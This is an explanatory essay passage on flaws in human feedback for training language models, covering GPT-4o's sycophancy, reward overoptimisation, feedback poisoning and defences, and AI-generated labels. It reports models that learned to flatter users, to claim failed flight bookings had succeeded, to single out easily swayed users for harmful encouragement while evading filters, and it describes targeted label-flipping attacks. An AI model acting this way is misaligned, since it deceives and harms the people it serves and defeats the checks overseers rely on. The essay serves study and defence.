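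The two posts also differ on whether using the ratings in training was new. The April post describes thumbs data as an ordinary part of training, while the May post describes it as an additional signal. Both could be true if OpenAI had previously used the ratings in some other way.

User ratings were a poor check on the updated model, whatever part they played in training it. The A/B test measured thumbs feedback, among other things, so if users reward flattery, the test would have favoured a flattering model for the same reason that training did. OpenAI's positive results from users were therefore weaker evidence of the model's quality than they seemed.

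### From 15 points to every time

Suppose, using invented numbers, that users approve 70% of answers that confirm their mistakes and 55% of answers that correct them. The gap isn't extreme, and users still approve most corrections. But a system that maximises approval will confirm mistakes every time, because confirming a mistake is more likely to get a thumbs-up than correcting it.

In practice, the penalty for straying from the starting model softens this. As with persuasive answers, training multiplies the odds of the favoured answer by e^(difference in approval / β), where a smaller β means a weaker penalty. If the model confirms 20% of mistakes before training, the results are:

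| Penalty | Share of mistakes confirmed | Average approval |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20% | 58% |
| β = 0.1 | 53% | 63% |
| β = 0.05 | 83% | 68% |
| β = 0.02 | 99.8% | 70% |

Anyone who looks only at approval will see a steadily improving product.

Adding a second reward signal can prevent this, but the balance may be delicate. Suppose the main signal scores a correction 0.10 higher than a confirmation, while the user signal scores the confirmation 0.15 higher. If the user signal has 35% of the weight, the correction comes out ahead:

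0.65 × 0.10 − 0.35 × 0.15 = 0.0125

At 45%, the confirmation is ahead by the same amount. If the penalty is weak enough, that change in weight turns a model that nearly always corrects mistakes into one that nearly always confirms them. This would fit OpenAI's belief that several modest changes together made the model more flattering, though nobody outside the company knows the real weights.

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes a reward model that predicted how often users of a deployed system would react to an answer with "Love". Across ten past updates, the predictions had a 0.95 correlation with the actual rate, and users who gave such reactions also tended to keep using the product. But the paper recommends using this score only alongside separate checks of helpfulness, factual accuracy, instruction-following and safety, because the score alone would mainly reward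 a positive tone.

### Training past the peak

Reward overoptimisation occurs when approval of a model's answers rises while the answers get worse. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured how this develops. Collecting enough human ratings would have been too expensive, so they used a large reward model in place of people. It labelled 100,000 comparisons, most of which they used to train smaller reward models. They then optimised answers against the smaller models and checked how the large one scored them.

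The large model's score rose at first and later fell, even as the small models' scores kept climbing. One way to optimise is to generate n answers and keep the one with the highest reward. For this method, the true score followed a simple curve:

true score = d × (α − β × d), where d² = ln n − (n − 1)/n

Here d measures how far the chosen answers have moved from the model's usual ones. The constants α and β depend on the reward model, and this β has nothing to do with the penalty. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, the curve gives:

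| Answers to choose from | d | True score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 150 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

So choosing the best of 60,000 answers would be worse than choosing the best of ten. Gao and colleagues worked out the form of their curve from tests with up to 1,000 answers, then confirmed it with 60,000. Reinforcement learning followed a slightly different curve.

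Larger reward models and more comparisons improved the true score. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models did barely better than chance. Penalising the policy for moving away from the starting model had much the same effect as stopping training early, although Gao and colleagues warned that this result might depend on their settings.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found a similar pattern in methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model. In *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) worked out that the achievable gain grows roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, provided that training also lets the policy move further from the starting model. Going from 1,000 comparisons to a million doubles the logarithm, so the gain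 rises by only about 41%, which suggests that collecting millions of free ratings may not make up for their low quality.

Gao and colleagues studied flawed copies of a judge whose verdicts counted as correct by definition. But users' thumbs ratings can themselves be wrong, as with the simulated hand's fake grasp, so copying them more accurately doesn't help with flattery.

### How often people prefer flattery

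In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) looked for this bias in data Anthropic had used for training. They had GPT-4 describe 15,000 pairs of answers by 23 features, such as whether an answer was truthful or well written, then tested which features predicted people's choices. Matching the user's views was consistently among the best predictors. But no single feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about six percentage points, and people also favoured truthful answers.

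They then wrote prompts around 266 common misconceptions and compared answers that agreed with the user to answers that corrected the user. The reward model for Claude 2, an Anthropic assistant, scored the flattering answer higher than a bare correction 95% of the time. When the correction also explained why the user was wrong, it usually scored higher, but on the hardest misconceptions the flattering answer still won 45% of the time.

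The 95% figure makes the problem sound worse than it is. The flattering answers were the best of 4,096 attempts, as scored by a similar reward model, while the corrections gave no details, so part of the preference may have been for a fuller answer. The 45% figure is better evidence because both answers argued for their claims.

Human raters generally preferred the explained corrections too, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. The raters were paid crowd workers who could not look anything up, and they were judging someone else's mistake. A user who clicks thumbs-up is often the person who made the mistake, so the experiment probably understates the problem with user ratings, though it can't show by how much.

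The effects on assistants were mixed. When the researchers used the Claude 2 reward model to pick the best of up to 32 answers, the chosen answers repeated users' mistakes less often. But during reinforcement learning, Claude 2 repeated users' mistakes more often and gave more biased comments on their writing. It was also sycophantic before reinforcement learning began, so human ratings at that stage can't have been the only cause.

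### Singling out users who are easy to sway

Williams and colleagues tested how far beyond flattery a model would go to earn a thumbs-up from users simulated by other language models. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that its developer had already trained to behave safely. After each round of conversations, they trained it to produce more of what earned a thumbs-up and less of what earned a thumbs-down.

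Within a few rounds, the model learned to do harmful things that pleased these users. In therapy-style chats, it encouraged people to give in to urges such as drug use. When a flight booking failed, it told users the booking had succeeded, because they couldn't see the error and disliked hearing about errors. On political questions, it strongly agreed with whatever the user seemed to believe.

Every simulated user in these tests rewarded bad behaviour, which is unrealistic, so the researchers reran the therapy chats with a population in which only 2% of users rewarded it and the rest preferred sound advice. The model learned to give harmful encouragement to the 2% and to behave properly with everyone else. It used background details in the conversation to tell the two groups apart, even when the text didn't describe the 2% as gullible.

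A little arithmetic with invented numbers shows why 2% is enough. Suppose the easily swayed users approve 90% of harmful encouragement and 40% of sound advice, while the others approve 10% and 80%:

| How the model behaves | Average approval |
|---|---|
| Encourages everyone | 11.6% |
| Gives everyone sound advice | 79.2% |
| Encourages only the easily swayed | 80.2% |

Encouragement raises approval by 50 points among easily swayed users, no matter how rare they are. When they are rarer, the model just has fewer examples to learn from. Overall approval rises by one point, so a company that watched only averages would have no reason to worry.

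Standard tests missed the harm too. On public benchmarks for sycophancy and toxic language, the trained models often scored about the same as before training, and when 2% of users were easily swayed, there was no difference. Adding ordinary safety examples to the training data did little to reduce the harm in therapy chats, even when those examples made up to three-quarters of the data. It did improve the benchmark scores, which could give a developer false confidence.

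Williams and colleagues also used another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. This often helped, but in the booking task the trained model stopped lying about the booking and started talking people out of the trip, which was harder for the filter to detect.

Real users might behave quite differently from simulated ones, and the researchers chose situations where they expected trouble. The experiment is best read as showing that this can happen, not how often. It also raises a question about combining user ratings with memory, as OpenAI did in April 2025, because an assistant that remembers someone has more clues about what will please them. OpenAI reported that memory worsened sycophancy in some cases, but gave no sign that GPT-4o had learned to target vulnerable people.

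### How much of it RLHF causes

Researchers agree that preference training can increase sycophancy but disagree about how far this is unavoidable. *Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (2026) takes the strongest position, that sycophancy is a structural feature of preference training and no amount of preference data can remove it. On this view, a comparison reduces many reasons for liking an answer to one choice, and agreement with the user is a surface feature that the choice still reflects.

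Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, found that training makes a model agree with a user's mistake more often only if, among the answers the model would give before training, those that agree tend to earn more reward. A model that never agrees with mistakes before training won't start to. In the earlier example, if the model had confirmed 0% of mistakes at first, multiplying the odds would have left it at 0%.

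To see how common the condition is, they added a user's wrong belief to factual questions. For each question, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the belief and 64 that corrected it, and scored them all with publicly available reward models. Agreeing answers scored higher on average for roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts. Choosing the highest-scoring of several answers increased sycophancy on those prompts and decreased it on the others.

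The reward favored the truth on most prompts, which is evidence against the claim that preference training must produce sycophancy. But the 30% to 40% where it didn't is a large share, especially since all the questions had a known right answer. Nobody can look up whether a business plan is brilliant, so the bias could be larger for the kind of flattery GPT-4o was notorious for.

Whether training increases or reduces flattery doesn't depend only on how often raters prefer agreement. Suppose raters compare one flattering answer with ten corrections. They prefer the flattering answer to nine of the corrections 55% of the time, but they prefer the tenth, which is excellent, to the flattering answer 90% of the time. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the flattering answer scores 0.2 above each of the nine and 2.2 below the tenth. The corrections score slightly higher on average, so gentle training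 would reduce the flattery, even though raters leaned towards it in nine comparisons out of ten. The model's ability to produce some very good corrections may therefore matter more than a slight bias among the raters.

Shapira and colleagues also suspect, but haven't tested, that the bias is strongest when the same person writes the prompt and rates the answers, since people who hold a misconception will prefer an answer that shares it. If they are right, the bias is strongest in user ratings, and it might also have affected Llama 2's comparisons, because Meta had raters write their own prompts.

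They propose subtracting a fixed penalty from the reward of any answer that agrees with a user's mistake. In the example with approval rates of 70% and 55%, a penalty of 0.15 would exactly cancel the advantage of agreeing, so the model would confirm 20% of mistakes, as it did at the start. The developer needs a reliable way to detect such agreement during training, which is hard when the user only hints at a belief. The penalty also doesn't remove any sycophancy from earlier stages of training.

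### What happened to users afterwards

Sycophancy did not end with the rollback. Shapira and colleagues cite 2025 studies that still found it in leading models, including when users asked for proofs of false mathematical statements. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 as a less validating default model. Two months later, Common Sense Media and psychiatrists at Stanford found that GPT-5 detected mental health problems better than GPT-4o but still missed harmful patterns that built up over a long conversation. Their tests covered only OpenAI's models and did not measure sycophancy in general.

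The effects on people are much harder to measure. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them went to hospital and three died. Some had spent hours a day with a chatbot that agreed with their delusions. These cases show that the harm can be grave, but not how common it is or what would have happened to the same people without ChatGPT.

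After GPT-5's release, OpenAI analysed a sample of conversations and estimated that 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, which would be about 560,000 people. Another 0.15% showed signs of heightened emotional attachment. Nobody can say how many of these cases sycophancy caused, because there are no matching figures from before the flattering updates or from similar people who don't use chatbots.

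An earlier study by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology followed 981 people for a month in late 2024 and found that those who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. This may be because unhappy people use it more. Even so, a company that treats frequent use as a sign of satisfaction when training a model may be counting some of its unhappiest users as successes.

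After the rollback, OpenAI promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. Whether this helps depends on how it measures satisfaction, since HH had also brought people back more often. OpenAI also said it would add sycophancy tests to its launch process, give more weight to testers' impressions, and let some users try new versions early. It committed to blocking a launch over bad behaviour even if the A/B test results were good.

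The commercial pressure remained. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025 the head of ChatGPT told employees that the safer version wasn't connecting with users. A memo linked to his message set a goal of increasing daily users by 5% before the end of the year.

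## Deliberately false feedback

The users who rewarded GPT-4o's flattery were presumably sincere, but other people give feedback they know is false, for instance to embarrass a company or to get junk mail past a filter. Better instructions and more time won't make their feedback more accurate, because they already know the right answer.

### Tay

On 23 March 2016, Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot that imitated the way 18- to 24-year-olds write online. *Microsoft Unveils Sarcastic Millennial Chat Bot Powered By Artificial Intelligence* (Vanian, 2016) reports that Microsoft built Tay from anonymised public data and material by a staff that included improvisational comedians. Tay recorded its conversations to tailor its replies to each person, and Microsoft expected it to get smarter the more people talked to it.

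Within hours of its launch, users had Microsoft's chatbot Tay posting racist and sexist messages on Twitter. Microsoft took it offline about 16 hours after the launch and blamed a "coordinated attack by a subset of people" who had exploited a vulnerability. The company's head of research said it was "deeply sorry" (Vanian, 2016, *Microsoft Says It's Deeply Sorry For Its Offensive Chat Bot*). Microsoft promised to bring Tay back only once it could better anticipate malicious users. A week later it accidentally put Tay online during a test, and soon withdrew it again.

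Much of what Tay posted required no teaching, although it is often remembered as a machine that users taught to hate. A news report from that week, reproduced in the AI Incident Database, found that many of the nastiest of Tay's more than 96,000 tweets were copies of what users had told it to "repeat after me". Other offensive tweets came unprompted. When a user asked whether the comedian Ricky Gervais was an atheist, for example, Tay brought up Hitler. Tay might have learned these unprompted remarks from users, but they could also have come from the public data.

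Users attacked Tay through the messages they sent it. False ratings take longer to work because they have no effect until the developer trains on them, along with everyone else's ratings. The developer has time to inspect them first, but a dishonest thumbs-up looks the same as an honest one, whereas anyone could see what was wrong with Tay's tweets.

### Spam marked as "not spam"

Gmail's spam filter learns partly from users' reports, which gives spammers a reason to lie. *Attacks against machine learning* (Bursztein, 2018) says that some of the most advanced spammer groups regularly reported huge amounts of spam as "not spam". Gmail faced at least four large attempts of this kind between the end of November 2017 and early 2018. Bursztein doesn't say how much damage they did.

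People also use false feedback against each other. In 2017, users of the message board 4chan left thousands of one-star ratings for CNN's app to pull down its ranking. Bursztein has seen attackers give fake likes to other people's legitimate posts, sometimes to get those people punished for cheating.

In 2008, Nelson, Barreno and colleagues showed that an attacker who controlled only 1% of the training messages could make the spam filter SpamBayes useless. Researchers have also studied how false training data could plant hidden behaviour in a model.

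There is very little public documentation of such attacks on deployed chat assistants. OpenAI's account of the April 2025 update concerns ordinary users, with no suggestion of sabotage. The lack of reports is only weak evidence that attacks are rare, because companies have little reason to publicise them and a careful attack would look like ordinary disagreement.

### A hundred false labels

The damage depends less on the number of false labels than on where they fall. Suppose a developer collects 1,000 comparisons between two kinds of answer, A and B, and honest raters prefer A 90% of the time. If someone flips 100 of these labels at random, A keeps the preference in

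0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82

or 82% of comparisons. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, A's lead in reward shrinks from 2.2 to 1.5, and a policy that maximises reward still chooses A.

Now suppose that all 100 flips fall on one topic, which makes up 15% of the data. Two thirds of the 150 labels on that topic are then false, and A is preferred there in only

1/3 × 0.9 + 2/3 × 0.1 ≈ 0.37

or 37% of comparisons. The reward model learns to prefer B on this topic, and the policy follows.

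| What happens to the labels | A preferred on the topic | A preferred elsewhere | A preferred overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| All honest | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| 100 flipped at random | 82% | 82% | 82% |
| 100 flipped on one topic | 37% | 90% | 82% |

A developer who checked only the overall figure couldn't tell the two attacks apart.

An attacker does even better by flipping only labels that favour A. About 135 of the 150 labels on the topic favour A, so 61 flips are enough to give B the majority. On a topic with only ten comparisons, five flips would be enough, or half a percent of the data. Training data on similar topics may offset the flips a little, but this helps least when the topic is unusual.

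A Meta experiment supports this reasoning. Ju, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case*, trained a small model to recognise unsafe chat messages, using 200 messages that simulated users had labelled safe or unsafe. Half of the users were honest and half were trolls of various kinds. When the model was trained on honest users only, its error rates on safe and unsafe messages averaged 4%. The table shows the results with trolls and the rough shares of false labels, estimated from the set-up, in which about one message in ten was unsafe.

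| What the trolls did | False labels, as a share of all labels | Error without a filter | Error with the best overall filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flipped most of their labels | 40% | 31% | 12% |
| Labelled mostly at random | 20% | 16% | 8% |
| Marked everything unsafe | 36% to 45% | 22% | 10% |
| Marked everything safe | 4% to 5% | 21% | 10% |
| Sent only hard-to-spot unsafe messages, marked safe | 40% to 50% | 21% | 28% |

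Trolls who marked every message safe did more damage than trolls who labelled at random, even though they got at most one label in twenty wrong and the random labellers got about one in five wrong. The first group's false labels were all on unsafe messages, which were scarce. That group also sent some harder messages, so the labels may not explain the whole difference.

### Estimating each rater's reliability

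The most direct defence is to work out how far to trust each person. If several raters judge every item, the developer can take the majority's answers as provisionally right and score each rater against them. The developer then recalculates the answers with more weight on the better raters, and repeats both steps until the answers settle. When raters choose between two options and make independent mistakes, the best weight for someone who is right with probability p is

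weight = ln(p / (1 − p))

A rater who is right 84% of the time gets a weight of about 1.7, and one who guesses gets 0. A liar who is right only 10% of the time gets −2.2, so the developer can reverse the liar's answers and learn more from them than from the honest rater's.

This calculation assumes that honest raters outnumber liars who coordinate. If three out of five raters tell the same lie, it will rate the liars as reliable and reverse the other two raters' answers. It also requires several judgements per item, but OpenAI paid for only one on most of its training comparisons.

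Test items with known answers avoid both problems, but they can only identify raters who lie often. Suppose a rater who is otherwise right 84% of the time lies about a single topic that makes up 2% of the work. On 50 test items, an honest rater with the same accuracy makes 8 mistakes on average, and the liar makes about 8.7. That difference is too small to detect, because the number of mistakes commonly varies by two or three by chance.

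### Limiting any one person's influence

Bursztein recommends capping the number of examples each user can contribute, or giving each further example from the same user less weight. Neither method requires the developer to know who is lying. With a cap of ten labels per account, the attacker who needs to flip 61 labels would need seven accounts.

Capping how much feedback each account can give works only if accounts are hard to get. Bursztein notes that limits on accounts and internet addresses have driven a busy black market in both. Paid raters are easier to identify, but each supplies a larger share of the data. If OpenAI's 40 contractors had split the work evenly, each would have supplied about 2.5% of the labels.

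That 2.5% is less dangerous if the developer assigns the work at random, because the contractor labels only about 2.5% of the data on any topic. The risk is greater when people choose their own topics. Llama 2's raters wrote their own prompts, as users of chat assistants do, so a small group could supply most of the ratings on an obscure subject.

Bursztein also suggests running the newly trained model alongside the old one on the same traffic, and launching it only if it does well on a trusted set of examples. These checks can catch an attack that got past the others, but only if they cover the topic the attacker chose.

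### Finding labels that don't fit

If each item has only one label, the developer can compare it with a model's prediction. Ju and colleagues divided their data into parts, trained a model on all but one, and used it to predict the labels in the remaining part. They removed every label that disagreed with the prediction, and repeated this for each part. When trolls flipped most of their labels, this reduced the error from 31% to 19%.

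Judging users as well as labels reduced the error further, to 12%. This version added up each user's disagreements, removed everyone who had too many, and then removed the remaining users' suspicious labels. It works because a troll tends to lie repeatedly, and ten doubtful labels from one person are stronger evidence of trolling than one. Only removing whole users left the error at 23%, because even trolls gave some correct labels.

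Removing all of the trolls' false labels would have brought the error to 8%, still twice the error for honest users, because less data remained to learn from. So false labels also worsen the shortage of good human input, even when the developer catches all of them.

The method assumes that the rest of the data is good enough to reveal false labels. No filter reduced the error caused by trolls who sent only hard-to-spot unsafe messages and marked them safe, and most filters increased it. The training data contained no correctly labelled messages of that kind, so the model had no evidence that these labels were wrong. An attacker who supplies most of the feedback on an obscure topic has the same advantage.

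The trolls were simulated, but Ju and colleagues also tried two of their methods on real conversations with BlenderBot 3, a public Meta chatbot. The methods again did better when they considered a user's other messages. However, the task was to detect bad messages, and the data contained no user ratings, so the test doesn't show how well the methods would catch people who rate dishonestly.

### Tolerating a limited number of lies

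Another approach leaves the false labels in and limits the harm they can do. In *RoDiF* (2026), a method for refining robot policies, the developer sets an upper limit on the share of false labels. Ordinarily, each comparison rules out policies that contradict it, so one false label can rule out the right policy. With a limit of 10% and 1,000 comparisons, RoDiF rules out a policy only if it contradicts more than 100 of them.

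This keeps the right policy among the candidates but doesn't always identify it. Suppose honest raters always prefer A, and an attacker flips 100 of the 150 labels on one topic. A policy that always chooses A contradicts the 100 false labels, while one that chooses B on that topic contradicts only the 50 honest labels. Both policies are within the limit, and the wrong one fits the data better.

Ni and Lai (2026), in *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, limit the influence of each comparison. After every attempt at a task, someone compares the attempt with a fixed reference, and an attacker who sees the honest answer may flip it. A false label does the most harm when it concerns behaviour the system knows little about, so each comparison gets the weight

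weight = min(1, limit / uncertainty)

where the uncertainty measures how little the system knows about that kind of attempt. With a limit of 0.1, a comparison with an uncertainty of 0.4 gets a weight of 0.25, and one with an uncertainty of 0.05 gets full weight. Weight times uncertainty never exceeds 0.1, so 20 flips can shift the estimate by at most 20 × 0.1 = 2 on the scale that Ni and Lai use.

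The result is a guarantee about regret, which is the total amount by which the system falls short of the best policy over all its attempts. With high probability, and leaving out constants, logarithmic factors and smaller terms, regret is at most

(d/κ) × √(K/α) + (d/κ) × C/α

Here K is the number of attempts, C is the number of flipped labels, d is the number of features that determine the reward, and κ measures how strongly raters' choices respond to differences in reward. The goal is to improve the system's worst outcomes, and α is the share of outcomes that count as the worst.

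Doubling the number of false labels can at most double the loss they add. If that number stays fixed while the system keeps practising, the effect on the average attempt fades. But if one label in a hundred is always false, C grows with K, and the guarantee allows a loss on every attempt that never fades. *Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback* (2026) notes that the best possible guarantees in related settings also worsen in proportion to the share of corrupted data.

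Ni and Lai tested the method in a small simulation with 6,000 comparisons, 20 of them flipped. Its average regret was 2,603 to 2,700, depending on the type of attack, compared with 5,367 to 5,505 for a version that allowed for lies but gave every comparison full weight. The gap was smaller when the system also had to learn how its actions led to outcomes, with average regret of about 3,600 versus 6,000.

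A method that ignored the possibility of lies sometimes had lower regret than the protected methods, but it was overconfident. With 80 flips, the true reward fell outside its stated margin of error at some point in all ten trials, while it always stayed within the protected methods' margins. The protection gives the developer a reliable margin of error, but not necessarily better behaviour.

The guarantee requires a known upper limit on the number of flipped answers, and a reward that is a weighted sum of known features. Chat assistants use neural networks as reward models, which don't fit that description, and their developers don't know how many answers are deliberately false. Weighting the answers also reduces the influence of honest ones about unfamiliar behaviour, which active querying is designed to collect.

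### Honest people who look like liars

Every filter of this kind treats disagreement as a warning sign, so it can discard honest input. When Ju and colleagues applied their filters to data from honest users only, the error rose from 4% to 5% or 6% with four of the six methods and stayed at 4% with the other two. In the test with label-flipping trolls, the best filter caught 83% of the troll examples, but only 54% of what it removed was troll data.

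An average error rate also doesn't show whose labels went missing. Someone with a sincere minority view disagrees with the model consistently, as a troll does. Suppose a filter removes everyone who disagrees with the majority's answers on more than 25% of items, and every rater makes random mistakes 16% of the time:

| Rater | Expected disagreement | Filter's decision |
|---|---|---|
| Shares the majority's views | 16% | Keep |
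| Lies about a topic that makes up 2% of items | 17.4% | Keep |
| Sincerely differs on topics that make up 20% of items | 29.6% | Remove |

The filter keeps annotators who lie carefully and removes those who honestly disagree, including all their labels on matters where nobody disagrees. As with majority voting, the reward model then learns from labels that overstate how much people agree. Ju and colleagues used messages that had a correct label, so their experiment can't show how often this would happen with questions of taste.

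A developer could have someone review suspicious labels before discarding them. If a filter flagged 10% of Llama 2's 1.4 million comparisons and each review took five minutes, the reviews would take about 11,800 hours. The reviewers would still have to guess whether an unusual preference was sincere.

### Raters who exaggerate

Some raters mean no harm but lie to pull a shared model towards what they want. Suppose five people say how blunt an assistant should be, on a scale from 0 to 10, and the developer uses the average. Their honest answers are 3, 4, 5, 6 and 8, which average 5.2. The person who wants 8 can answer 10 instead and raise the average to 5.6. If the people who want 3 and 4 respond by answering 0, the average falls to 4.2, and the data no longer reflect what the group wants.

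The same thing can happen with comparisons, where someone who wants shorter answers can choose the shorter one even when they think the longer one is better. Llama 2's raters could also say how much better an answer was, so a rater who always clicked "significantly better" would have had more influence on the reward model.

Using the median, the middle answer, removes the incentive. The median is 5 in this example, and stays 5 when the person who wants 8 answers 10. That person could move it only by answering below 5, which would make the result worse for them. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) formally defines this property for RLHF, calling a training method strategyproof if no rater can do better by answering as though they had different values, whatever data the others provide. A weaker version allows each rater to gain a small, fixed amount by lying.

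The median encourages honest answers, but it can leave people less satisfied overall because it ignores how far away the other answers are. Suppose three people want 5 and two want 10, and each person's dissatisfaction is the square of the distance between the result and what they want. The median of 5 gives a total dissatisfaction of 2 × 25 = 50. The average of 7 gives 3 × 4 + 2 × 9 = 30, but only if everyone answers honestly, and the average gives them a reason not to.

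The median also works only when the options lie along a single line and everyone prefers results closer to their own favourite, but an assistant's behaviour varies in many ways at once. In the 1970s, Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite independently proved that no rule without chance can make honesty everyone's best strategy if it can produce three or more outcomes and lets people rank them in any order, unless one person decides the result. Designers therefore have to restrict the preferences people can express, use chance, or accept some incentive to lie.

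A strategyproof method would not stop a saboteur either. It ensures that people gain nothing by misrepresenting what they want, but a spammer who wants spam delivered can say so honestly, and the method will count that preference like any other.

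## Replacing or rationing human judgements

Voting, test items and most other defences against bad feedback require extra human judgements. Developers can reduce the number they need by having a model or a program do the judging, or by asking people only about the items whose answers will help training most.

### Google's comparison of human and AI feedback

In *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023), Lee, Phatale and colleagues at Google tested whether a language model could replace human raters. They trained some systems on people's preferences and others on a model's preferences, a method called reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), then had people judge the results.

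The systems learned three tasks: summarising Reddit posts, giving helpful replies, and giving harmless replies to users who might be asking for something dangerous. For each task, public datasets already contained pairs of answers and a person's choice between them. For the AI version, Lee and colleagues replaced that choice with one made by PaLM 2 Large, a Google language model. They trained much smaller models from the same family.

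For summaries, the researchers gave the model a prompt describing what makes a summary good, such as accuracy and coverage of the post's main points, followed by the post and both summaries. They asked which summary was better and why. They then added the model's explanation to the prompt and measured the probabilities it gave to "1" and "2" as its next output. They used those probabilities as the label, so two nearly tied summaries each got a value close to 0.5. They ran each comparison once in each order and averaged the results. If a summary gets 0.8 when it comes first and 0.5 when it comes second, its label is 0.65.

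| Task | Model's agreement with human choices | Result with human feedback | Result with AI feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 78.0% | Beat the baseline 73% of the time | Beat the baseline 71% of the time |
| Helpful replies | 69.1% | Beat the baseline 64% of the time | Beat the baseline 63% of the time |
| Harmless replies | 72.1% | 76% of replies harmless | 88% of replies harmless |

The baseline, the same small model before reinforcement learning, gave harmless replies 64% of the time. People who compared the two trained systems directly preferred the one trained on AI feedback 50% of the time for summaries and 52% for helpful replies, so neither system had a reliable lead.

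Lee and colleagues compared the 78% with the 73% to 77% agreement among the people who had rated the same kind of summaries. This comparison makes the model look better than it is, because they tested it only on pairs where the human rater was very sure, and those are the easiest to get right.

Length also inflated the gains over the baseline, because both trained systems wrote summaries that were more than a fifth longer. After a statistical correction for length, the win rates fell to 61% with human feedback and 59% with AI feedback, so the gap between the two remained small.

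On summaries, a reward model trained on AI labels predicted new human choices 74.2% of the time, compared with 79.3% for one trained on human labels. Yet people liked the systems trained with the two reward models equally. This accuracy, the usual measure of a reward model, is therefore an imperfect guide to how well the model will train a policy.

Training also worked when the judge was not a stronger model. When the smallest PaLM 2 model supplied the labels, it agreed with people only 62.7% of the time, but the resulting system still beat the baseline 68% of the time. In another version, the small model scored each new answer from 1 to 10 during training, without a separate reward model. This worked better than training a reward model on the small model's labels, perhaps because a reward model becomes outdated as the model being trained changes. On the task of writing helpful replies, the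 judge and the model being trained started out identical, and training still improved the model.

Combining human and AI feedback didn't help. A system trained on both kinds of label beat the baseline 71% of the time, compared with 74% for one trained on human labels alone, a difference that could be due to chance. But Lee and colleagues treated both kinds of label equally, and suggested that other mixtures might do better, such as using AI feedback first and human feedback afterwards.

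### The price of a label

Lee and colleagues estimated the cost of an AI label from GPT-4's prices at the time, although PaLM 2 had done the labelling. Each comparison took two runs, with 830 tokens of input and 61 of output per run:

2 × (830 × $0.03/1,000 + 61 × $0.06/1,000) ≈ $0.06

The estimate for a human label uses the list price of Google's labelling service, about $0.11 per 50 words. A post and two summaries averaged 304 words, so a human label comes to $0.67, about 11 times the cost of a label from the model. The comparison leaves out the cost of training raters and setting up the model.

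Models newer than PaLM 2 are better judges and cheaper. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues, 2026) compared human and model labels on comments left on German political parties' TikTok accounts. The task was to distinguish hostility towards immigrants from criticism of immigration policy. A crowdworker's label cost $0.083, nearly 80 times as much as a label from OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which cost about $0.001.

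The researchers found that small classifiers trained on 24,774 labels from GPT-5.2 did considerably better than those trained on 3,800 human labels, at about a tenth of the cost ($28 versus $316). This doesn't show that one GPT-5.2 label was as good as one human label, because there were more than six times as many GPT-5.2 labels.

The wording of the question affected both human and model ratings. In an early trial with one broad question, people agreed barely more than chance would predict. Hakimi and colleagues then split it into two narrower questions, which asked whether the comment was about immigrants or immigration and whether it portrayed those groups negatively, and agreement rose to a moderate level. GPT-5.2 flagged 30.2% of the comments with the broad question and 21.8% with the narrow ones. Model labels had their advantage only with the narrow questions.

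The researchers still needed human labels to show that the model had done well. Three to six raters labelled each of 1,200 comments, and the researchers scored every classifier against the majority label. An independent expert agreed with the majority on 88% of a sample.

*Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) describes a method that combines human and model judgements more closely. Model judges receive almost the same written guideline as the human raters, and up to eight earlier comparisons chosen for the pair being judged. In Google's summary experiment, eight fixed examples lowered the model's agreement with people from 77.4% to 69.8%, so examples may help only if the judge is capable enough or the examples are relevant enough.

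### Principles instead of labels

People still have to tell a model judge what a good answer is. In Constitutional AI, which Yuntao Bai and colleagues at Anthropic introduced in 2022, they do this by writing a list of principles. One principle might be to prefer the answer that gives less help to someone planning a crime.

Training has two stages. In the first, the model answers a provocative request, criticises its answer using one of the principles, and rewrites it. The developers then train the model to give the rewritten answers straight away. In the second, the model writes pairs of answers to new requests, and a model judge picks the answer in each pair that better fits a principle. These choices replace human ones in training the reward model.

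This changes the human job from judging thousands of answers to writing and revising a short document. A developer who wants a different policy on medical advice can edit a principle and rerun the labelling, without retraining a team of raters. Raters also need to read fewer hateful or dangerous answers. Outsiders can read the principles and object to them, which they can't easily do with a million individual ratings.

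A model that judges responses by a principle such as "avoid harm" has to work out mostly for itself what the principle requires in each case. If a user asks how much of a medicine is dangerous, the model has to weigh the chance that the user is a worried parent against the chance that they are planning an overdose. Human labels would show how people weigh the two, whereas the model's judgement depends on what it learned in earlier training.

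Lee and colleagues point out that the reward model in the original Constitutional AI system still learned from human as well as AI preferences, and that Bai and colleagues hadn't compared the two directly. Lambert treats Constitutional AI as one of a larger family of methods that use models to judge or generate training data.

### What model judges get wrong

When a model compares two answers, their order can determine which one it picks. In Google's test on summaries, researchers showed each pair in both orders. PaLM 2 Large picked the same position both times in 18% of pairs, nearly always the first. The smallest model did so in 56% of pairs, nearly always choosing the second. Averaging the results from the two orders removes most of this bias but leaves those pairs nearly tied, so the smallest model consistently preferred one answer in fewer than half the pairs.

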